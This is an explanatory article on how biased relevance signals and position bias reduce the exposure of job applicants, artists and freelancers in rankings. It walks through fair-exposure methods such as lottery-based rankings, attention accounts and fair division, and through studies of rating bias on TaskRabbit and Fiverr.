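# How biased data costs workers, artists and writers their place in search and recommendation, and what fair-exposure methods do about it

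## How biased records lower a provider's place in a ranking

Search engines and recommender systems determine which items people see, and in what order. A search engine responds to a query, while a recommender system suggests songs, jobs or articles without one, mostly based on what the user did before. An item provider is a person or organisation that stands to gain when an item is seen, such as a job applicant with a profile, a shop selling a product or a newspaper publishing an article. The term simplifies a little, because one music track may benefit a singer, session musicians, a songwriter, a producer and a label, as Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey of the field, *Fairness in Information Access Systems*.

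A place near the top of a list can bring providers income, work or a reputation. Researchers in fair ranking study whether systems distribute these places fairly. Much of their work starts from the worry that the records a system uses to judge relevance partly reflect prejudice and past exclusion.

### From a request to a ranked list

A large system cannot examine every item closely for every request, so it works in stages. Fang, Singh and Tao (2024), in *Fairness in Search Systems*, describe the usual sequence. A fast retrieval method first picks some hundreds or thousands of candidates from the whole collection, and the later stages consider only those candidates. A slower model then gives each one a relevance score, an estimate of how useful the item is to this person with this request. The system sorts the candidates by score, sometimes reorders them for variety or business reasons, and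 shows the result.

The system then records what people do as relevance signals. These include ratings, which users give on purpose, and clicks, plays, purchases or hires, which users generate just by using the system. Engineers use the signals to train the next version of the model.

The case for sorting by score goes back to Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* ("IR" is information retrieval). The probability ranking principle holds that the best ranking lists items in decreasing order of their probability of relevance to the user. It is easy to see why with discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a common measure of user utility. DCG divides the relevance of each item by a number that grows with its position, and adds up the results:

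DCG = sum over positions *i* of relevance(*i*) / log₂(1 + *i*)

*Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) uses a small invented set of university applicants, of whom the best four score 14, 12, 11 and 10. Ranked in that order, they have a discounted cumulative gain (DCG) of 31.4. Swapping the first two lowers it to 30.6, because the higher score now gets the smaller weight. Every swap that puts a lower score above a higher one reduces DCG in this way, so ranking applicants from highest to lowest score gives the highest DCG.

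Robertson showed that the principle fails when its assumptions do not hold, and identified the main problem as its treatment of each document independently of the rest. For example, a second article that repeats the first is worth less to the reader than its score suggests. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) accepts that sorting by estimated merit serves users when the estimates are unbiased and certain, but argues that it treats the people being ranked unfairly when the estimates are uncertain. Even with perfect estimates, the principle maximises utility for users without counting utility for providers.

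### What a position is worth

People look at and choose items near the top of a list whatever their relevance. This is position bias. Eye-tracking studies show it, and part of the reason seems to be that users trust the system to have put the best results first. Exposure is the attention an item can expect from the positions in which the system shows it, and the usual formula borrows the discount from DCG:

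exposure at position *j* = 1 / log₂(1 + *j*)

The top place gets an exposure of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50, the fourth 0.43 and the tenth 0.29. If the system varies its order from one user to the next, an item's exposure is the average over those orders. A group's exposure is usually the average over its members. This formula is a convention. Zehlike and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of exposure, and that some models instead assume that attention falls geometrically.

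Still, the formula shows that equally good applicants can get unequal exposure, because only one can come first and the second gets 37% less. In the full list of eight invented applicants, the men hold places 1, 2, 4 and 7 and the women hold places 3, 5, 6 and 8. The women's average score is 29% below the men's, and by the formula their average exposure is 35% below.

A small difference in score can produce a large difference in exposure, because a provider's position depends on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example of six job applicants whose scores barely differ but whose exposure differs a great deal. A biased record can therefore do damage even if it lowers a provider's score only slightly.

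### Four ways in for societal bias

Societal bias is prejudice or past exclusion that affects the relevance signals, even when the records are accurate. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of redlining, the American housing practice that kept Black families from buying homes in wealthier neighbourhoods. An accurate survey of family wealth today will show a large racial gap, because this unjust policy closed off a main way of building wealth. Other records describe the world inaccurately.

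Prejudiced judgement is the most direct way for bias to enter the records. Black and white students in American schools face discipline at very different rates, which Ekstrand and colleagues attribute partly to teachers perceiving the same conduct differently depending on the child's race. Schools then record each judgement as a fact about the student. Prejudice enters ratings, clicks and hiring decisions in the same way. If recruiters skip good applicants with foreign-sounding names, the log shows little interest in their profiles, and a model trained on the log gives similar profiles low scores.

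Sparse data can harm a group of applicants even when nobody is prejudiced. Suppose an employer has ten applicants from a group it has hired for years and ten from a group it has rarely hired, and half of each group would do the job well. The model has plenty of records for the familiar group, and gives five of its applicants a 0.9 probability of success and five 0.1. It has few records for the other group, so it gives all ten applicants 0.5. Both sets of estimates are right on average. But the five applicants with a 0.9 probability rank first, so if the employer interviews only five people, it interviews nobody from the group it has rarely hired.

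*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) identifies this difference in certainty as a separate source of unfairness and proposes a ranking rule that amounts to a fair lottery among the relevant candidates, group by group. The gap in the data also tends to persist, because a lender sees which borrowers default but never learns which of the people it turned away would have repaid. Similarly, an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

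Deleting gender or race from the data does not solve the problem, since other features can stand in for group membership. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a job site whose profiles come mostly from men. If men and women describe themselves differently, the model may treat typically male phrasing as a sign of ability and rank a woman with the same career but different phrasing lower. Bias can also enter before anyone trains a ranking model, through the word embeddings that many systems use to represent text. These are lists of numbers that position each word according to the words that tend to appear near it. Fang and colleagues cite a well-known case in which such embeddings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

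The remaining route is the feedback loop, in which items shown less gather fewer signals and then rank lower still. For example, if listeners like two singers equally, one in ten of those who notice either singer's song might play it. The first singer happens to start on top, so all of 1,000 listeners notice her song, while 630 notice the second singer's. The first song gets 100 plays and the second gets 63. A model trained on raw plays will score the second singer more than a third lower. If a newcomer then overtakes the second singer, her exposure drops again.

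A missing click is ambiguous because the user may have disliked the item or never seen it. In *Fair ranking*, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) think early exposure matters most here, so much that withholding it could threaten small providers' survival. A feedback loop can widen or shrink a gap, depending a lot on how the system handles the gap at each step.

### Prejudice, position and popularity

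The story of the two singers involved no prejudice. Position bias can open a gap even between providers whom everyone regards as equals, and so can popularity bias, a system's tendency to show popular items even more often than their popularity justifies. Both biases hurt new artists, even those from a favoured group. A woman in a male-dominated genre may face societal bias as well as these two, and the effects of all three multiply.

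It helps to distinguish these biases because correcting one can leave another in place. An engineer who knows how attention falls with position can divide the second singer's 63 plays by 0.63 and recover the 100 she would have had in first place. Now suppose that one in five of the listeners who would otherwise play her song skips it because she is a woman. She gets about 50 plays, and the correction raises them to 80. It doesn't recover the other 20 because they weren't lost to position, yet the 80 can be mistaken for an accurate measure of her song's appeal.

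Fang and colleagues observe that researchers who work on "debiasing" mostly try to make results more relevant and judge their methods by relevance, while those who work on fairness measure how outcomes differ between people or groups.

### Whose loss, and how to measure it

A provider who ranks too low loses an opportunity. Only one item can hold first place in a list, so one provider can take that place only by displacing another. Good results for one user, by contrast, do not usually make another user's results worse. Users can still be treated unfairly, for instance when a job site shows women worse-paid vacancies than men. The same person may be a user when she looks for vacancies and a provider when recruiters search for her.

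Stereotyped portrayal is a separate harm. When an image search for "CEO" returns mostly men, the women left out may lose no income, but searchers come away with a narrower idea of who runs companies. The harms also overlap. Ekstrand and colleagues note that a system that under-exposes minority candidates may also lead recruiters to believe such candidates are rarer than they are.

Exposure is the usual measure of a provider's opportunity, but it is imperfect. Patro and colleagues stress that equal exposure may not lead to equal hiring, because employers can discriminate among the candidates they see.

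There are two basic ways to say what fair treatment would be:

- Individual fairness asks that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar treatment. In a ranking, two equally qualified applicants should have about the same exposure, and the difference between their exposures measures the failure.
- Group fairness compares averages. It usually looks at a protected group, one defined by gender or race for instance, and asks whether its members' outcomes are in some sense on a par with everyone else's. For the eight university applicants, average exposure is 0.60 for the men and 0.39 for the women, a gap of 0.21.

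A ranking can meet the group standard and still fail the individual one, because group averages can match even when a highly qualified woman is at the bottom of the list. A ranking can also be fair to several groups but unfair to people who belong to more than one of them. For example, a top ten can have the proper share of women and of Black candidates but include no Black women.

### Where a remedy can act

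A designer who wants to help under-exposed providers can correct the estimated relevance scores to remove the effects of prejudice or exclusion. She can also leave the scores as they are and constrain the ranked output, for example by requiring that women hold at least four of the top ten places. A third option is to change the system's objective so that it optimises exposure for providers as well as utility for users.

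Machine-learning papers mostly divide fairness methods by timing instead. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing changes a finished model's output. These categories only partly match the division between constraints on the output and new objectives. A constraint on the output is normally applied in post-processing through re-ranking, which reorders a scored list before anyone sees it. A new objective is normally applied in in-processing. The designer adds a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises, with a weight that sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. But a re-ranking program can also optimise a mix of fairness and accuracy, using scores from an unmodified model.

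Correcting the estimate fits the timing scheme worst, since it can happen at any stage. One can reweight the old records before training, penalise the model during training if it judges one group less accurately, or adjust the scores afterwards. Because rankings from a fixed formula involve no training, Zehlike and colleagues classify methods for them separately, by whether they change the scores, the formula or the ranked outcome.

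The stage at which a fairness method is applied matters in practice. Fang and colleagues consider pre-processing versatile because it works with any model, but later steps may leave it with little effect on the final ranking. In-processing can find better compromises between accuracy and fairness, though the optimisation is harder and the results on training data may not carry over to new requests. Post-processing can guarantee a group its share of places and needs only the scores and the group labels. However, it inherits every error in those scores, and it cannot put four women in the top ten if retrieval supplied only two.

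### Do the scores reflect merit?

Most remedies rest on an assumption about what the scores mean, whether or not their designers say so. Both surveys of fair ranking take two opposing assumptions from the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. Under "what you see is what you get", scores reflect merit, and differences between groups are real. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same distribution of merit, and any difference in their scores comes from biased measurement or unequal treatment.

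Average scores on the mathematics section of the 2015 SAT, an American university entrance test, were 428 for Black test-takers, 457 for Latino, 534 for white and 598 for Asian, according to figures quoted by Zehlike and colleagues. Under the merit assumption, an admissions ranking can take these scores at face value. Under the equality assumption, the gaps are effects of unequal schooling and a skewed test, and the ranking should undo them. A position between the two is also possible. Scores overstate the potential of students who can afford a lot of test preparation and understate that of students without it, which is a reason to distrust the gaps without being sure that they should be zero.

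Data alone cannot settle whether the groups have equal merit, because test results, clicks and past hires measure merit only indirectly, and their accuracy is in dispute. Ekstrand and colleagues add that the equality assumption can also be read as a decision to treat the groups as equal for the purpose at hand, rather than as a factual claim.

Someone who trusts the relevance scores will tend to favour proportional exposure, which allocates exposure in proportion to relevance. Someone who attributes the group differences in scores to bias will tend to favour equal exposure, which gives groups the same average exposure whatever their measured relevance. Equal exposure makes results somewhat less relevant for users if the scores were sound. Proportional exposure stops position bias from widening the gap between groups, but it preserves any prejudice already in the scores. Many methods combine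 fairness and utility in one formula and so fall somewhere between the two assumptions, and a few have a setting that moves them from one to the other.

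## Six job applicants and the proposal to share out exposure

Much of the work on fair exposure builds on *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, a 2018 paper by Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims, two computer scientists at Cornell University. They treat attention as a scarce good and show how to find the ranking that serves users best while still dividing attention fairly. The operator chooses the definition of fairness.

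Their main example is a job site that ranks six applicants for a software engineering post. Three are men, with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three are women, with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant.

Sorting by score puts the men in places 1 to 3 and the women in places 4 to 6. By the usual formula, the men get exposures of 1, 0.63 and 0.50, an average of 0.71. The women get 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36, an average of 0.39. The women's average relevance is 4% below the men's, but their average exposure is 45% below. Singh and Joachims put the women's loss at 30%, which is close to their shortfall from an equal share. If all six applicants had the same exposure, each would get 0.55, and the women's average of 0.39 is 29% less than that.

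### Finding the best lottery

No single list can give the two groups equal exposure. Whichever group holds first place gets at least 12% more than the other, even if its other two members take the last two places. But the site can show different lists to different employers, chosen in effect by lottery, so that the two groups get equal exposure on average.

There are 720 ways to order six applicants and more than two quintillion ways to order twenty, so nobody can search through all the possible lotteries directly. But a lottery's effect on exposure and DCG depends only on how often each applicant lands in each position. Singh and Joachims therefore describe a lottery by a square table of probabilities, in which P(*i*, *j*) is the chance that applicant *i* appears in position *j*. Every row adds up to 1 because each applicant has to be somewhere, and every column adds up to 1 because each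 position holds one person. For six applicants, the table has 36 numbers.

Writing u(*i*) for the relevance of applicant *i* and v(*j*) for the exposure at position *j*, the two quantities of interest are:

exposure of applicant *i* = sum over *j* of P(*i*, *j*) × v(*j*)

user utility = sum over *i* and *j* of u(*i*) × P(*i*, *j*) × v(*j*)

Both formulas are linear because neither multiplies one unknown probability by another. A rule such as "the women's average exposure equals the men's" is linear too. Maximising a linear quantity under linear conditions is a kind of problem called a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly and quickly.

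The solution is a table of probabilities, which a site can't show as search results. But Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that every such table can be written as a weighted mix of ordinary rankings, at most 26 of them for six applicants. The site picks one of these rankings at random, using the weights as probabilities, and shows it. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the choice to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same list.

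The simplest lottery for the six applicants is a coin flip between the sorted list, which puts the men first, and a list that puts the women first. Each group then gets the top half of the list half of the time, so both have an average exposure of 0.55. The sorted list has a DCG of 2.581 and the women-first list 2.553, so the coin flip averages 2.567, a loss of 0.6%.

The linear programme can do slightly better. One optimal solution is a coin flip between the order man, woman, woman, man, woman, man and the same order with men and women swapped, with each group's members ranked by score. Employers lose only 0.43%, because the best man and the best woman always hold the top two places. Singh and Joachims report almost the same loss, from 3.8193 to 3.8031, in an experiment with slightly different scores.

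The optimal lottery is harder than the simple coin flip on the weaker members of each group, though. The best and third-best men have scores of 0.80 and 0.78. The coin flip gives them exposures of 0.72 and 0.43, while the optimal lottery gives them 0.82 and 0.37. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that the constraint removes this kind of disparity between groups but can leave it between individuals within a group. One could treat each applicant as a group of one, but that would require many more constraints.

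### Three rules compared

Equal exposure ignores relevance, which matters little here because the applicants hardly differ. But Singh and Joachims also consider a case where the men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The rule would lead to the same lottery, and roughly every second applicant on the list would be of no use to the employer. The ranking's usefulness to employers, as measured by DCG, would fall by 21%.

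In the sorted list, the men get 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. Proportional exposure brings this ratio down to 1 by giving the men an average of 0.56 and the women 0.54, a 4% gap that matches the gap in relevance. The site could do this with the same two alternating lists, showing the one that starts with a man 62% of the time. Employers would lose 0.40%, nearly the same as under the other rule for these applicants.

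Equal and proportional exposure can differ more on real data. Singh and Joachims took 25 news articles from two sources and used readers' ratings to measure relevance. Sorting by rating put the first article from the smaller source in fifth place. Equal exposure moved it up to first or second, while proportional exposure changed almost nothing, because the sorted list was already close to proportional.

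Their remaining rule concerns impact, which they measure in clicks. An employer clicks on an applicant if she notices him and finds him relevant, so expected clicks equal exposure times relevance. The rule requires each group's average clicks to be proportional to its average relevance. For the six applicants, this is nearly the same as equal exposure. With equal exposure, the women get about 4% fewer clicks because 4% fewer employers find them relevant, which is the proportion the rule requires. Under proportional exposure they would get about 7% fewer, because their lower relevance would reduce both their exposure and the share of employers who click after noticing them. Applied to individuals, the impact rule would require everyone to have the same exposure whatever their relevance, and Singh and Joachims doubt that it makes sense at that level.

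### What happens when the scores are prejudiced

All of this assumes that the site measures each applicant's relevance accurately. In a footnote, Singh and Joachims acknowledge that the men's small lead may come from 3% of the employers being gender-biased, and say they are not addressing this problem. The example is simple enough to show how their method would handle such bias.

Suppose the six applicants are equally good and the women score 0.03 lower purely because of prejudice. Both groups then deserve an average exposure of 0.55. Sorting gives the women 0.39, which is 29% too little, while proportional exposure gives them 0.54, which is 2% too little. The rule removes most of the harm without correcting the prejudice, because most of the harm came from position bias magnifying a small error in the scores.

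The rule offers much less protection against a large bias. Because it ties exposure to the score, a bias that cuts a group's scores by some fraction cuts its exposure, relative to the other group's, by the same fraction. The table shows the women's average exposure as a share of the men's, again assuming that all six applicants are equally good.

| Prejudice multiplies the women's scores by | Sorting by score | Proportional exposure | Equal exposure |
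|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 (impossible with six applicants) | 1.00 |

If prejudice halves the women's scores, proportional exposure means giving them half as much exposure as the men. With three men and three women that is impossible, because even the men-first list gives the women 55% of the men's exposure. The linear programme then has no solution, and the closest the site can get is the sorted list it started with. Singh and Joachims discuss such cases in general, and note that adding applicants from neither group, or from the higher-scoring one, widens the range of exposures that a lottery can reach.

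Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, tried the same thing on real scores from several datasets, including the entrance exam results of about 385,000 applicants to the Indian Institutes of Technology and a large collection of film ratings. They multiplied one group's scores by roughly 0.8 or 0.6 and calculated how much exposure the proportional rule would assign. For the exam results and the films, the affected group's relative exposure fell to 0.80 and 0.60 of its proper level. In the other datasets it fell to between 0.81 and 0.89 under the milder bias and between 0.63 and 0.77 under the more severe one. A system that followed the rule exactly would look fair by its own measurements but give the affected group much less exposure than it deserved.

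A site can measure position bias by showing the same applicant in different places, then divide it out of the scores. It could divide out prejudice too if it knew how large the prejudice was, but it can't show the same applicant as a man to some employers and as a woman to others. Vardasbi and colleagues instead assume that the two groups' true scores have the same distribution, and look for the factor that makes the observed distributions match. This is a statistical version of the "we're all equal" assumption. They soften it by pooling many searches, so that a group can still be stronger in one search and weaker in another.

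The correction restored the affected group's relative exposure to between 0.90 and 0.97 of its proper level, but it depends on an assumption about how true merit is distributed. For the exam results it estimated factors of 0.73 and 0.55 where the real ones were 0.8 and 0.6, so it overcorrected. It also failed in two of 32 further tests, in which the affected group's true average was only 0.3 times the other's. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) models prejudice in the same way and proves that, also under an assumption about the distribution of merit, representation constraints can recover almost all the utility that prejudice destroys.

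Having little data about a group causes a related problem. In the experiments in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, when the model was less certain about one group, exposure constraints typically selected different fractions of the relevant candidates from each group.

The Cornell group later returned to the question put off in the footnote. *Fair Ranking with Biased Data*, a presentation by Singh, Yadav and colleagues, separates allocating exposure by merit from estimating merit without bias, and lists stereotypes among the biases to remove. But the correction it develops in detail is for position bias, so it doesn't remove the effect of prejudice on clicks.

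### A running account for each individual

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, independently proposed proportional exposure in the same year, but for individuals. The attention each person receives, divided by their relevance, should be the same for everyone. A single ranking can't achieve this, so they require it over a long series of rankings.

The system keeps a running account for each person. In every ranking it credits her with a share of the total relevance, which is the attention she deserves, and records the share of attention her position brought her. If A(*i*) is the attention person *i* has received so far and R(*i*) the relevance she has accumulated, then:

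unfairness = sum over *i* of |A(*i*) − R(*i*)|

At each new search, the system reorders the list to make this sum as small as possible. People owed attention tend to move up, and people who have had more than their share tend to move down. A quality floor limits the reordering by requiring the new list's DCG to be at least a fraction θ of the sorted list's. Because each person must occupy exactly one place, this is an integer programme, which is harder to solve than a linear programme. Biega and colleagues therefore consider only 100 people per search, made up of the few most relevant and those owed the most attention.

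If everyone is equally relevant and only first place gets any attention, people take turns in first place. In a test with 100 such people, each person came first once in every 100 rankings, and unfairness returned to zero after each round of 100.

For a more realistic test, they used Airbnb listings from Boston (3,944), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), and took guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. They repeated a single ranking 20,000 times, and also repeated a cycle of seven rankings, by cleanliness, location and so on, 3,000 times. They assumed one of two patterns of attention rather than measuring it. Either the first place gets all the attention, as when a ride-hailing app offers a single driver, or attention halves with each place down to the fifth.

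When the system always sorted by rating, unfairness grew at every search. Reordering with no quality floor stopped this growth. With a floor, success depended on how close the ratings were:

- In the cycle of seven rankings, even θ = 1 worked very well. This setting allows the system to swap only listings with tied ratings, but there were many ties at the top.
- In an artificial dataset, relevance fell exponentially down the list and the first place got all the attention. Any θ of 0.5 or more then prevented reordering altogether.

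Biega and colleagues also ran about 20,000 queries on data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, ranking people who had written answers. The pattern was the same, but the accounts took longer to balance because each person appeared in few rankings. This delay is a weakness for people whose income depends on their ranking, since a freelancer who needs work this month gains little from an account that balances after several thousand searches.

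Because Biega and colleagues assume that the scores are proportional to true relevance, the method also passes on any prejudice in guests' ratings. They recommend equal attention instead when the operator suspects bias and cannot confidently correct it. That advice is sensible, but it applies to many of the situations in which people want fair rankings.

Biega later helped to identify two ways in which such accounts can make a system look fairer than it is. One is that a total over all individuals can hide very bad treatment of a few. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore minimises the largest individual gap instead. On data from RateMDs, where patients rate doctors, this reduced the largest gap by 70%. The 2018 account method reduced it by 28%, and the lottery method of Singh and Joachims, adapted to individuals, by 3%. The comparison slightly disadvantaged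 the lottery method, because the list stayed unchanged whenever the linear programme had no solution. On the other three datasets, the account method did about as well as the new one.

The usual measures also count all attention as a benefit. A doctor who comes first in a search for bad doctors is credited with that attention, and may then be ranked lower in a search for good ones. When the researchers counted attention from negative searches as a loss, the scores on all the fairness measures changed, and groups in particular were often treated less fairly than the usual measures had indicated.

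### Can relevance stand for worthiness?

Proportional exposure needs more accurate scores than sorting, which only requires the model to get the applicants' order right. Suppose two applicants have true relevance of 0.8 and 0.4, but the model scores them 0.9 and 0.8. Sorting still ranks them correctly, but the proportional rule gives the weaker applicant 89% of the stronger one's exposure instead of half.

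Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, ask whether relevance scores are fit for this second job. They suspect that researchers have used them mainly because they were convenient. Engineers developed relevance scores to help searchers, and what an employer gains from seeing a candidate may differ from what the candidate gains from being seen. The paper proposes five criteria that scores should meet before anyone uses them to decide how much exposure a person deserves:

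- Credibility: people of higher true worth get higher scores.
- Consistency: the scores settle down as the model sees more data.
- Stability: repeated training runs give about the same scores.
- Comparability: the ratios between scores match the ratios between true worths, for individuals and for groups.
- Availability: everybody has a score, and the scores are distributed like the true worths.

They tested scores that a model had learned from simulated clicks, on three datasets of 50,000 items. Two were artificial and had equal numbers of men and women. The third consisted of Wikimedia articles, each relevant or irrelevant to one particular query. The researchers grouped these articles by whether their location was in Europe. The simulated users were more likely to notice items near the top, and the training procedure corrected for that. The researchers trained the model for 500 rounds and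 repeated the process with ten random starting points.

On all three datasets, the scores met the criteria of credibility, consistency and stability but failed comparability and availability. For individuals, the correlations between the learned scores and the true ones were 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, below the researchers' threshold of 0.3. Group averages were much more accurate. For the Wikimedia articles, the ratio between the two groups was 1.02 in the learned scores and 1.04 in the true ones. The failure on availability is weaker evidence, because the test compared continuous predictions with whole-number grades, which would have different distributions even if the model were very good.

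These failures made little difference to the measured fairness of the rankings. On one artificial dataset, the ratio between the two groups' exposure per unit of relevance was 2.21 with the learned scores and 2.18 with the true ones. On the other, the ratios were 3.41 and 3.42. The differences were larger when one group outnumbered the other, and at some proportions the system appeared fairer than it was.

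It isn't surprising that the group averages stayed accurate, since the simulated users had position bias but no prejudice. If users had clicked on women only 60% as often as on equally relevant men, the ratio between the groups would have been badly wrong, even though the scores could still have been consistent and stable. A real site can check consistency and stability, but it can't check credibility or comparability because it doesn't have the true worths. So the criteria that are easiest to test are the ones prejudice is least likely to affect.

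### Why in proportion?

According to *Beyond Exposure* (2026), proportional exposure is still the most common fairness measure in online ranking algorithms. Joachims, one of its inventors, has since criticized it. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022), he and Saito observe that nobody has given a principled reason why exposure should be proportional to relevance instead of, say, to its square. Using the square would make little difference to the six applicants, since the women would get 7% less exposure than the men instead of 4%. But if two applicants had scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the weaker one would get a quarter as much exposure as the stronger one instead of half.

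They also object that exposure to the wrong people is worth little. A site could satisfy the rule while showing men to employers with high-paying jobs and women to employers with low-paying jobs. *Beyond Exposure* similarly argues that equal exposure need not bring equal earnings if providers earn different amounts from the same amount of attention.

Saito and Joachims give a small example in which the rule leaves someone worse off than chance would. In a job-site version, a bank and a hospital each look at only the top applicant on their list. Ana's relevance is 0.8 to the bank and 0.5 to the hospital, and Bea's is 0.3 to the bank and 0.4 to the hospital. Their totals are 1.3 and 0.7, so proportional exposure gives Ana 1.3 of the two top places and Bea 0.7. Under that rule, the best arrangement for the employers is that the bank always sees Ana and the hospital sees Bea 70% of the time.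 Bea's expected benefit is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, whereas ordering the applicants at random would give her 0.35.

Saito and Joachims propose maximising the product of the applicants' benefits, an idea from the economics of fair division. A product is close to zero if any one factor is, so the site can't neglect anyone completely. In the example, the bank would always see Ana and the hospital would always see Bea. Their benefits would be 0.8 and 0.4, both better than chance, and neither would want to trade places. The employers' total utility would be 1.20, compared with 1.23 under proportional exposure.

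Prejudice also affects this objective differently. If it halves all of Bea's scores, it halves the product for every arrangement, so the best arrangement stays the same. Proportional exposure would have given her far less exposure. But in a single search, such as the one for a software engineer, maximising the product gives all applicants the same exposure, regardless of relevance. Employers would lose 0.8% of DCG with the original six scores, but 22% with the scores of 0.82 to 0.80 and 0.03 to 0.01. Bea also loses her protection if only some employers are prejudiced. If the bank alone undervalues her, the site will tend to show her to the hospital, and she may never get a chance at the bank.

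## Freelancers on TaskRabbit and Fiverr

TaskRabbit and Fiverr are online marketplaces where customers pick a freelancer from a ranked list. Researchers have studied two ways prejudiced customers can harm freelancers there. Customers' ratings and hiring choices become relevance signals, which can lower a freelancer's place in later searches. Customers can also pass her over when she appears near the top of the list. Methods that share out exposure adjust the ranking after these signals are collected and before customers choose, and they correct neither problem.

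### Reviews, ratings and search rank

Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected worker profiles from both sites in late 2015 for *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*. TaskRabbit customers hired workers for household jobs, such as moving and cleaning, in 30 American cities and rated them with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers collected all 3,707 TaskRabbit profiles. Fiverr customers hired workers for online jobs, such as translation and logo design, and rated them from one to five stars. The researchers sampled nine types of work on Fiverr and collected 9,788 profiles.

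Workers do not state their gender or race on either site, so the researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge both from profile photographs. All the results therefore concern perceived gender and race, which is roughly what a customer would see. The raters could not label 12% of TaskRabbit workers and 56% of Fiverr workers, often because the profile showed a logo or no picture. In the main Fiverr comparisons, the researchers treated workers with no picture and workers whose picture did not show a person as separate groups.

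The researchers then used regression to compare workers who were alike in other respects. For TaskRabbit they controlled for completed tasks, time on the site, recent activity and "Elite" status, a badge for busy workers with very good reviews. For Fiverr they controlled for time on the site, response time, languages, length of the self-description and links to social media accounts. When they compared review counts, they also held ratings constant. They found these differences:

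- On TaskRabbit, white women had 10% fewer reviews than comparable white men, and Asian men had 13% fewer. Black workers had lower ratings, but the gap was tiny, with an average score of 0.97 out of 1 against 0.98 for white workers.
- On Fiverr, Black workers had 38% fewer reviews than comparable white workers. Their average rating was 3.0, against 3.3 for white workers. Asian workers also had lower ratings after the controls, while women had slightly higher ratings than men.

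The Fiverr averages seem to include unrated workers as zeros, since the median rating for workers without a picture is 0 on a scale that starts at 1. Part of the racial gap in ratings may therefore come from differences in the share of workers who have any ratings.

In searches the researchers ran in TaskRabbit's ten largest cities, Black men and white women ranked lower than comparable white men, while Black women ranked higher. According to Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*, white men ranked 6.5 out of 15 on average and Black men 7.4. By the usual formula, a drop of that size in the middle of a list reduces exposure by about 5%. The pattern also varied by city, with the gender gap in New York running opposite to those in San Francisco and Chicago. On Fiverr, none of the factors the researchers measured, including ratings, predicted rank.

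These results fit the idea of a feedback loop only loosely. White women on TaskRabbit had fewer reviews, but workers with more reviews did not rank higher, and the gaps in rank remained when the researchers held ratings and reviews constant. Hannák and colleagues suspect that the algorithm learns from other customer behaviour, such as clicks, which they could not see. They think it unlikely that TaskRabbit meant to discriminate. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told BloombergQuint in *Studies Show Racial and Gender Discrimination Throughout the Gig Economy* that the problem was systems that let people act on their biases.

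### Did prejudice cause the gaps?

In the regressions, workers with otherwise similar profiles had different reviews and ratings depending on their perceived gender and race. This doesn't establish that prejudice caused the differences, because the researchers could not observe how well anyone did the work and did not know where customers lived. If customers prefer workers from their own town and the town is mostly white, that preference looks like racial bias in the data.

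Controls can also hide discrimination. White women on TaskRabbit averaged 35 reviews and white men 57, a gap of 39%, which the controls reduced to 10%. Most of the gap was therefore associated with differences in experience and activity, including the number of tasks completed. But if customers often passed women over, women would have completed fewer tasks as a result, and controlling for completed tasks would remove some of the effect of discrimination from the measured gap. The Fiverr model doesn't include completed jobs, so the 38% gap could mean that customers hired Black workers less often or that they reviewed them less often after hiring them.

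An experiment can separate these explanations by showing people the same work under different names. Results for gender conflict. *Expectation vs. reality* (Tran Nhat and Teubner, 2025) describes two experiments in which people rated women more harshly than men, but only when the work was poor. Four other experiments found no gender bias and put any effect at less than 0.2 stars. In the paper's own experiment, with 198 participants, whether a worker's gender matched the job's stereotype had no general effect on ratings. It mattered only among participants who strongly associated the job with one gender, and that finding came from an exploratory analysis.

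The evidence on race is stronger, because one home-services platform changed its rating scale without warning. Jun and colleagues studied the change in a 2025 *Nature* paper, which they summarise in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. Under the old five-star scale, customers were less likely to give five stars to non-white workers. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, so non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income.

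The researchers' explanation is that a customer with a mild bias may take one star off good work but will rarely call it bad. In follow-up experiments, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale, and this tendency was weaker when they rated with a thumbs up or down. The platform lost little information by switching, since 85% of customers were already giving five stars, as Murray reports in an article for Rice University's business school.

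The study covered only male workers on one platform. TaskRabbit already used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in 2015, and Black workers there still had lower ratings, but the gap was very small. The gap on Fiverr, which used a five-star scale, was larger. The sites differ in too many ways for this comparison to be a proper test, but it is consistent with the study's finding.

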